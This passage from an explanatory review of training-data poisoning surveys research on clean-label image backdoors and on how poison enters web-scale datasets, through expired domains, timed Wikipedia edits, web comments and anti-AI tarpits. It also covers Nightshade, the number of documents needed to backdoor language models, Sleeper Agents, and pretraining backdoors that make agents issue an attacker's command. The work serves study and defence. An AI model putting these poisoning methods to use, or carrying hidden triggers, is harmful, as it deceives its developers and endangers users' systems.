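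The simplest remedy is to add the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class. To teach a model that the trigger means "bird", for example, the attacker would add it to some pictures of birds. Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even when they marked 1,250 pictures, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

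The same approach would have worked on the spam filter with ten ordinary, correctly labelled emails, because naive Bayes counts the unusual word even when the other words are enough to classify the message. A neural network is less likely to learn the trigger this way. If it can already recognise a bird by its shape and feathers, its loss on that picture is low, and using the mark would hardly lower it further.

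Turner and colleagues therefore made the marked pictures harder to recognise, but kept the changes small enough that a person would still agree with the label. One method used a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other made small pixel changes that increased the loss of a separate, already trained classifier. The second method worked better. With 75 correctly labelled pictures and a clearly visible trigger, it succeeded more than 50% of the time for half the classes.

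A fainter trigger required more poisoned pictures. Turner and colleagues also had to deal with data augmentation, in which the trainer randomly flips and crops pictures. A mark in one corner became almost useless because cropping could remove it, so they repeated it in all four corners. With these changes, the attack needed at least 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the training set. As in the face-recognition attack, the attacker could use a stronger trigger after training than during it. Whenever the faint version worked more than 20% of the time, the fully visible one worked almost every time.

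Turner and colleagues also tested their explanation by following the loss on the poisoned pictures throughout training. With the trigger present, the loss was as low as on clean pictures, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same pictures, the loss stayed high, which suggests that the network had learned to classify them mainly by the trigger. Adding a little random noise to make the pictures harder to classify usually strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. They suggest that when a picture has almost no recognisable content left, the network can classify it using only a weak link between the trigger and the label, and that this link is too weak to override clear evidence of another class in a normal picture.

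## How poisoned content gets into training data

The experiments described so far start with poisoned data already in the training set. A real attacker has to get it there, usually without knowing which pages a developer will collect or which of those will survive filtering. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two situations in which the attacker doesn't have to guess, because the dataset's design reveals what to change or when.

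### Web addresses that change hands

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright stop their publishers from distributing the pictures themselves. Someone can buy an expired domain and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's publisher saw one picture and the user gets another.

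A 2022 check of ten datasets found that between 0.29% and 6.48% of each one's pictures were on expired domains. The share was generally higher in older datasets, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of each dataset, which is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M.

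An attack like this affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To find out how often people still downloaded them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The buyer of a domain controls the picture but not the caption, which is in the published list. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for captions that already contained the word they wanted. For each of ten target words, they chose 1,000 such captions and replaced the pictures with copies of a single unrelated image, all on their own computers. They then trained a model that matches pictures with text, and it gave the unrelated image the wrong label for six of the ten words, although the 1,000 copies made up 0.00025% of the dataset. Buying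 all the needed domains would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

### Snapshots taken on a timetable

The other weakness concerns Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site, so they train on complete copies that it publishes at regular intervals. If a copy includes a bad edit, the edit stays in that copy even after Wikipedia's editors undo it on the live site, which they usually do within minutes.

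When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, it copied its English edition twice a month. Each copy took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, so an outsider could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. The researchers combined these estimates with 18 months of records of how quickly editors undid edits, in which about a third of reversals took more than an hour. They calculated that a well-timed bad edit would have ended up in the published copy for at least 6.5% of English articles.

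The 6.5% figure is an estimate, because the researchers never edited an article. It ignores bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which would make poisoning that much of Wikipedia very difficult in practice. But an attacker targeting only a few articles could try again with each new copy of the site. Of the 35 smaller editions the researchers examined in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest rate was 25.3%.

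Before publishing, the researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six now come with cryptographic hashes of the images, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. The check is optional partly because it discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images originally in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Many of the mismatched images could have changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

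For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be applied. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the process.

### Comments under other people's articles

Both attacks depend on how a particular dataset is put together. Common Crawl stores the pages it visits, so buying a domain later doesn't alter the stored copy. Graf and colleagues therefore tried to estimate how often a public comment left on an ordinary web page would make it into a training set.

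They split the problem into three steps. The page must have somewhere to leave a comment, the comment must survive when software extracts the text from the page, and the page must then pass the developer's filters. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To test the next two steps, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own and ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives

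$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. Out of 100,000 crawled pages, about 3,400 would have comments, 2,445 of those would keep the planted comment after extraction, and 134 would reach the training set. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 0.15% and doesn't explain the difference.)

Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker using comments could therefore reach about twice as many documents as someone who controlled every Wikipedia article. The comparison is rough because the comment figure is a share of crawled pages, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of documents in a finished collection. It also assumes that the attacker comments on every page with a comment section. Each comment would add only a few dozen words to a page that somebody else wrote.

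The 3.4% figure is probably too high as an estimate of where a stranger can post. In another sample, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. If that share applied here and the other two rates stayed the same, the result would fall to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. An attacker could open accounts, but websites also use moderators and spam filters, which the experiment didn't test. Graf and colleagues posted only to test websites on their own computers, to avoid harming real ones.

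Even a low rate could be enough for an attacker who needs few documents. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were sufficient. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many. But most of those pages have no comments, which an attacker can see before posting. By the same calculation, an attacker who posts only on pages with comments would need about 6,300 successful posts, provided that Common Crawl later collects those pages.

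The filters removed most of the planted comments, but there is little evidence that they did so because the comments were poisoned. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the altered ones, and many pages failed because they weren't in English. These filters evaluate whole documents, so a short comment is more likely to pass if it appears under a good article. This may also be why Graf and colleagues had little success when they used a language model to repeatedly revise the comments to get more of them through.

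Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues found that this removed nearly all the poison made of random characters, and that one artificial trigger word survived in only 6.7% of documents. But when the poison was an ordinary sentence claiming that one company was better than another, the claim survived 65.3% of the time. Good paraphrasing preserves the meaning of a text, including any false claims.

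Advertisements let a buyer place text on thousands of other people's websites, but they didn't work as a route into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most of the slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. They then visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code. Most advertisements appeared in separate frames that the crawler couldn't read as part of the page, and none of the text it did collect came from an advertiser.

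### Traps set by opponents of AI

Some people are already openly trying to get bad data into training sets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the tools that opponents of AI discuss on Reddit and followed the output of three of them. Two are crawler tarpits, which waste a crawler's time with an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, is a service that produces text and code containing deliberate errors. Website owners can set up their sites to send its output to AI crawlers.

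Three annotators checked a sample of Poison Fountain's output. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code samples, such as broken logic or the misuse of a real function. In one case, the code did the opposite of what it should have when a value was missing. The text had similar problems, including a report on a baseball game involving a team that doesn't exist.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the code through the filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a code-writing model. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, a code-sharing site. They barely reduced the share of defective code, and 65.2% of the audited samples that passed were defective. Real code has bugs too, so we can't tell from the defect rate alone how much harm this code would do.

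This result depends on the code reaching a source that StarCoder2's developers would use. They collected files from public repositories, not web pages, so somebody would first have to upload Poison Fountain's output to a repository. Another tool already automates the uploading, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much of the code has reached training sets this way.

They did find text and code from these tools in Common Crawl. In the first six months of 2026, the archive stored 564 different documents from three addresses that people had shared on Reddit. Most came from Nepenthes, one of the tarpits, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' own developers ran all three sites, so we can't infer from these counts how often crawlers pick up such material from ordinary users' websites.

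One Nepenthes page also reached FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models. Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two crawls and found the page, with a timestamp that matched the Common Crawl copy to the second. Those crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and in a separate test about 3% of archived Nepenthes pages passed FineWeb's filters, so we should expect about one to reach the dataset.

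The page was nonsense, generated by a program that strings words together based on which words tend to follow others. It was one of hundreds of millions of documents, so it is very unlikely to have affected any model. But its inclusion confirms that a page made to obstruct AI crawlers can get through every stage of a real curation pipeline.

### Why filters miss fluent errors

Developers designed these filters to remove the junk that makes up much of the web, such as menus, lists of keywords and broken text. Simple rules check features such as a document's length, its share of symbols, and whether its lines end with punctuation. These rules are fast enough to run on billions of pages, but they don't test whether a statement is true, so "Replace the brake fluid every two years" and "Replace the brake fluid every twenty years" would get almost identical scores.

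Zhang and colleagues showed how much FineWeb's filters depend on a page's form by building their own tarpit pages and changing one feature at a time. The text was equally meaningless either way, but 91.9% of the pages passed when each paragraph ended with a full stop and only 16.4% passed without it.

More sophisticated filters use a model trained to recognise good writing, but they don't solve the problem. One such model, which rates how educational a page is, gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than real text from FineWeb (1.21 against 1.14). Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the poisoned text looks like technical documentation. Another common measure, perplexity, is low when a language model can easily predict a text. Fluent, conventional sentences are easy to predict even when they are wrong, and Poison Fountain's text had lower perplexity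 than FineWeb's.

Some pipelines removed much of the poisoned text. The filters for C4, another public dataset, accepted 50.8% of it, while FineWeb's accepted 13.0% and those of a third dataset, DCLM, only 0.1%. Most removals came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which technical documentation often breaks. The rule removed genuine documentation even more often, so a developer who relaxed it to recover useful manuals would also let in more of the poison.

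Code is a little easier to check because a computer can test whether it follows the programming language's rules, but nearly all of Poison Fountain's code passes that test. To discover that a program does the wrong thing, a developer would have to run it and know what it was supposed to do, which is rarely practical for millions of files written by strangers.

### Poisoning as self-defence

Even the people Zhang and colleagues studied discuss poisoning text and code far less than they discuss tools that alter pictures. Many artists object to companies training image generators on their work without permission. They can ask companies not to crawl their work, but the companies can ignore them. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) proposed poisoning the pictures to make ignoring such requests costly.

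Nightshade uses much the same idea as the feature collisions in the previous section. For example, it slightly alters a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog, but an image generator's internal features for the picture resemble those of a cat. The picture keeps the caption "dog", and a model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The attack needs no special trigger because people already use the word "dog" in their prompts.

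Shan and colleagues argue that this is feasible because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. Among 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns they examined each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. An attacker therefore has to outweigh only the pictures related to the word being targeted. Poisoned pictures also have more effect than ordinary ones because they all push the model towards the same wrong idea, while ordinary pictures vary so much that they push it in different directions.

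In the experiments, models trained with 50 poisoned pictures drew the wrong thing 70–80% of the time, and with 200 they did so more than 84% of the time. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky". Poison designed with one model worked at least 72% of the time on others. Filters for unusual pictures or mismatched captions caught less than half of the poison.

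But these numbers come from fairly small training runs. In three of the four cases, the researchers updated an existing model with 100,000 new pictures, so 100 poisoned ones were about 0.1% of the new data. They trained the fourth model from scratch on a million pictures and found that the poison had to equal about 2% of the clean pictures related to the chosen word. "Dog" appears with about 0.1% of the pictures in the 600-million collection, or 600,000. If the same 2% applied at that scale, the attack would take at least 12,000 poisoned pictures. Large numbers of artists could produce that many, but they might have to agree on which wrong idea to teach, since all the poison for a given word in the experiments taught the same one.

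People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025) reports that by June 2025, people had downloaded it and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style, more than 8.8 million times. Downloads don't show that the poison works on commercial image generators, and the evidence from Shan and colleagues is limited to models they trained themselves.

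There is also good evidence that a company could remove the poison. Because Nightshade is public, anyone can use it to make poisoned pictures and study what they have in common. *LightShed* (2025) describes a detector built this way, which recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without mistaking any clean ones for poison. The detector also removes Nightshade's changes, and the University of Cambridge (2025), where some of the researchers work, says this makes the pictures usable for training again. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) concludes that tools like Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection".

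Shan and colleagues anticipated that someone might learn to detect Nightshade, but argued that it would still be useful. If a company found the poisoned pictures and threw them away, the artists' work would stay out of the training data, as they wanted. This argument fails if a tool can also remove the poison, because the company could then train on the cleaned pictures. The remaining protection is the cost of running such a tool on billions of pictures, and it is hard to know how much that would discourage a large company.

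### Did the chatbot learn it or look it up?

A false claim on the web can also reach a chatbot's users without being in its training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can repeat what they find. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network about a third of the time. The network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages, and NewsGuard and others suspected that it was publishing more for AI models than for human readers. The repeated claims could have come from training data or from web searches, and the two are easy to confuse.

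That may well be its aim, but the test doesn't show that the network has poisoned anyone's training data. Seven of the ten chatbots cited articles from the network, which suggests the chatbots had just found them in a search. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small test of four chatbots, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found the problem to be much less common. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites. They argue that this happens mainly when a question is so specific that reliable sources have written little about it.

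As with prompt injection, blocking the source solves the problem only if the chatbot is finding the claims through search. To check, its developer can turn off search and ask again. If the model still repeats a claim, it may have learned it in training, but not necessarily from the Pravda network, which mostly copies material that also appears elsewhere.

So far, the best evidence from deployed systems is about what chatbots retrieve. Tay is still a clearer example of strangers changing a public system through training than anything in these newer studies. The Nepenthes page shows that unwanted material has reached a released dataset, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the tools' output to measure its effect. Graf and colleagues changed the preferences of small models with poisoned comments, but they put those comments into the training data themselves.

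Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. In CC3M, they found one suspicious domain, but its new owner had only replaced the pictures with advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of domains from LAION-400M. These checks date from around 2022 and covered only two datasets. Because the researchers looked for domains that had changed hands, they would have missed an attacker who had owned a website from the beginning.

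## How much poison is enough, and whether later training removes it

The last section assumed an attacker might need 250 poisoned documents. That figure comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how the amount of poison affects a backdoor. None of the models went through post-training, so the experiments show how easily a model learns a backdoor, but not whether a finished assistant would still have it. Other studies have tested whether backdoors last, with conflicting results.

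### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents constant while the amount of clean data grew. Earlier work on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption large models look fairly safe, because an attacker would have to supply a billion tokens to poison 0.1% of a trillion.

Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They ran each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned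 documents in random positions and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish. Each poisoned document started as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They couldn't have measured a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests at that stage, because a model that hasn't learned to refuse will answer them anyway.

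To test the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 unfamiliar passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Gibberish has high perplexity, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. At every model size, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so for the 13B model the whole attack came to

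$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

That rate is about 22 times lower than the 600M model's, yet the largest model wasn't much harder to poison. This suggests that success doesn't depend on the rate.

The AI company Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and in its charts the result looks slightly less uniform. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500, it rose by about 355 to 460 at all four model sizes.

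The researchers tried only three counts of poisoned documents, so 250 isn't an exact threshold. In the charts, the two largest models started to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have fallen just short of the number needed. Document length matters too. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could be sure of getting one page into the training data could make that page longer. In its view, the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting their text included at all.

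### When the count matters more than the rate

Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They did this by continuing the pretraining of a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned examples. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

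The attack was less efficient when many poisoned examples were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Poisoned examples scattered across the web would rarely be concentrated in one batch.

The count also dominated in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

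$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for a success rate of 50% gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times more data would therefore require only about a fifth more poison. These numbers are illustrative, because the researchers warn that small changes to their data could have produced a different formula.

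The trainer's settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the size of the dataset did. The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to get above 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. When they kept the dataset at 1,000 and changed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, the number needed ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

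In the Llama experiments, the researchers always included as many examples of refusing a harmful request as poisoned examples of answering one, so only the amount of unrelated, harmless data increased. The results don't show what would happen if a developer added many more refusals. As in the spam-filter example, the number of poisoned examples may matter less when the clean data contains a lot of evidence against the poison. The next section describes an attack, Phantom Transfer, whose success varies with the proportion of poisoned examples.

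We can compare count and rate for a behaviour with no trigger using experiments by Graf and colleagues. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that were identical except for swapped company names. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the sentence that favoured the attacker's choice, averaged over three pairs of companies.

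Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at any given poisoning rate a larger model received more poisoned tokens. The 65M model at a rate of 0.01% trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and scored 9.5 percentage points higher than a clean model. The 709M model at 0.001% trained on about 280,000 and scored 11.1 points higher. The effects were similar even though the rates differed by a factor of ten. Across all 15 results, the effect rose almost steadily with the number of poisoned tokens, from 3 points to about 20, and then leveled off.

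This suggests that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data even without a rare trigger, at least before post-training. Ordinary web text probably contains few direct comparisons between these companies, so the result doesn't rule out that contrary evidence would weaken the poison. An attacker trying to change what a model says about a heavily discussed subject might face much more contrary text.

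These experiments were also much smaller in scale than the training of the largest commercial models. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training.

### Medical misinformation

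An attacker who wants to spread false claims doesn't need a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) put false medical information into a popular training dataset. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the training data with false information increased harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

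That is a small increase, and the poisoning rate is about six times the rate that was enough to produce gibberish in the 13B model. But the two results measure different things. If the trigger for a gibberish backdoor comes up, the user will see at once that something is wrong. A person asking for medical advice may have no way to recognise a false answer, and the attack doesn't require them to type anything unusual.

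Alber and colleagues also proposed a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. According to the review, it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, though about a fifth of its warnings were false alarms. The defence requires a reliable database for the subject, but nobody has to find the poison in the training data.

### What clean training can remove

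A backdoor can fade when a model continues to train on clean data. After the German backdoor in Pythia had reached almost 100% success, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

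Fine-tuning had a stronger effect on the Llama backdoor. When the model was trained on all the poison first and then on 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate dropped almost to zero, regardless of the amount of poison. But an outsider's poison is more likely to be spread throughout the dataset, and Souly and colleagues found that spreading it made the attack more successful.

The researchers also tried training against the unwanted behaviour, using questions in German that had English answers. For two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples reduced attack success to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 reduced it to almost zero. This test favours the defender, because the researchers knew that the backdoor involved German and could write examples that discouraged it. A developer who didn't know about a backdoor could only hope that ordinary post-training had the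 same effect.

### The first tests of persistence

The best-known early evidence that post-training might fail to remove backdoors is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, one of which made a model insert vulnerabilities into code. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

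Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Hubinger and colleagues inserted these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. It is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. The experiments show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that a model has already learned, but they don't show that an outsider could plant one by poisoning web pages.

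To test this more directly, Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data itself. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then turned them into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation on clean data. They tested four attacks:

| Intended behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
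|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat the prompt, including any private instructions | Yes | Survived, with larger models leaking more |
| Prefer one product, or state a false fact, in a comparison | No | Survived as a consistent bias |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

Safety training is most directly designed to prevent the attack that failed. The poisoned conversations even took their harmful requests from the public dataset that Zhang and colleagues later used to teach the models safe answers. Nothing in the post-training data taught the models how to respond to the gibberish trigger, so post-training was less likely to change that behaviour.

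Zhang and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which is that their models weren't capable enough to learn the harmful behaviour. The trigger still had an effect after safety training, but it often made the models write incoherent text instead of following the request. A better model might have given a coherent and harmful answer. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

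They also tested the gibberish attack at lower rates. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or a million poisoned tokens, but not at 0.0001%. Souly and colleagues planted the same type of backdoor with less than half as many tokens (420,000, from 250 documents), so we don't know whether a backdoor from that few documents would have survived this post-training.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

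An agent that acts on a user's computer could do much more damage than a chatbot that writes gibberish. In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether poison in the pretraining data could still affect such an agent after several stages of clean post-training.

The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. This training included supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a fixed command that would let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

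The tests used two types of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The ordinary-looking trigger was a type of file path that could naturally appear on a particular organisation's computers, so a user could set off the backdoor with a normal request.

In the most effective version of the attack, the poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. These are the average results from three training runs, after all the post-training:

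| Model size | Ordinary trigger, one try | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% is the figure that the study emphasises. It means that when the researchers ran each prompt 32 times, the 4B agent gave the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the prompts. This is always at least as high as the success rate for a single try, and usually much higher. If an agent has a probability *p* of giving the command each time, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success is

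$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

With *p* equal to 1%, this is about 27%. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker only has to succeed once. It suits an attacker who can keep trying, but the single-try figure is better for estimating the risk in any one request. For the ordinary trigger, the single-try figure was still about half.

The rare trigger worked fairly often on a few prompts and not at all on most, so its results were much less even than this formula would suggest. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success on each try, 32 tries would have worked at least once for about 44% of prompts, but they did for only 10.5%. On those prompts, the command appeared in about 17% of tries.

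Results also varied a lot between training runs. With the ordinary trigger and 32 tries, the 1.7B model's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% when only the random seed changed. The 4B model was more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%. There is good evidence that the 4B model was more vulnerable to this trigger than the smaller ones, but three model sizes are too few to predict how a much larger model would behave.

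Post-training did not remove the backdoor, and fine-tuning made it easier to observe. Before fine-tuning, the 4B model gave the command for an average of 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, again counting 32 tries. Afterwards it did so for 92.0%. The researchers explain that the model first had to learn the agent's conversation format. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning then changed the result by less than two percentage points.

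The form of the poison mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced documents that stated the connection with sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the success rate in the 4B model fell from 92.7% to 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and from 10.5% to zero for the rare one. They suggest that the conversations taught a pattern of response that clean conversations could overwrite, while the documents taught something closer to a belief. Later training showed the model how to use a command line but never contradicted what the documents had taught.

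The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. After post-training, they gave the command in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent, while clean models never gave it.

### Does the 250-document result apply to agents?

Most of these results required far more poison than Souly and colleagues used. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as 250 of their documents contain. At a rate of 0.0005%, the 4B agent still gave the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger, but in only 0.07% of single tries. This result came from one training run.

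They also ran five tests with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, and the finished agents never gave the command. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the documents were much shorter. At the 0.0005% rate, 2,500 documents made up 500,000 tokens, an average of 200 tokens each. So 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

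The behaviour was also more complicated than writing gibberish. It was measured after post-training, so we can't tell from these runs whether the models never learned the backdoor or learned it and then lost it. The runs do show that 250 documents aren't enough for every attack.

The number of poisoned documents also didn't predict success very well in the other small runs. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, a 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens gave the command for 20.8% of prompts, while a 4B model trained on 100 billion gave it for 0.8%. The smaller model's higher poison rate could be part of the reason. But these were single runs, and results in the main experiment varied enough between seeds to make such comparisons unreliable.

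### Planted preferences that fade in larger models

Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite relationship between model size and persistence. They trained models on passages that favoured one company, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model's bias fell from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4, so about 40% of it remained. The 1.3B model's bias fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, so about 14% remained.

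The effect before fine-tuning was about 20 points at every model size, but the same fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger models. When the poison had no question-and-answer labels such as "Q" and "A", the largest model showed no bias towards the chosen company after fine-tuning.

The trend is less clear at lower poison rates. At 0.001%, the bias remaining after fine-tuning was 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. The largest model lost a bigger share of its original bias, but it had started with more. With only three pairs of companies, some of these small differences could be noise.

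### Why the trends might differ

The use of 32 tries doesn't explain the disagreement, because the single-try results for the ordinary trigger in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also increased with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. But the two studies measured different things. In the agent study, a model succeeded only if it wrote a complete command correctly, and larger models may simply be better at that. Graf and colleagues only compared the probabilities of two sentences, so a small model didn't need to write anything. Part of the increase in the agent study could therefore reflect greater ability rather than a more persistent memory of the poison.

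The behaviours also differ in how much ordinary training affects them. A backdoor applies only when the trigger is present, and clean fine-tuning data rarely or never contains it. A general preference can influence many answers, so training that changes how the model answers questions may weaken it even if the data never mentions the companies. Larger models might adapt more completely to the new style of answering.

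This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used a similar measure and also included preference optimisation after fine-tuning. For this attack, they saw no clear relationship between model size and persistence, although they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is relatively little for the largest one.

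The variety of the poison may also matter. Graf and colleagues used 40 short passages for each pair of companies. At the highest poison rate, the 1.3B model was trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens, so it must have processed each passage many thousands of times. The agent study used a large collection of documents that varied in topic and style. A model can reduce its loss on repeated passages by memorising their wording, whereas on varied documents it helps more to learn what they have in common. If larger models are better at memorising, repetition could make their preferences more dependent on the original wording and easier for fine-tuning to disrupt, though neither study tested this.

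The studies also tested models of different sizes. Graf and colleagues' largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, while the strongest agent result came from a model with 4 billion. Their size ranges overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, so persistence could fall with size among very small models and rise again among larger ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to plant a preference and a triggered command in the same models, use equally varied poison for both, and measure how well each persists after the same post-training.

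## Finding poisoned examples by inspecting the data

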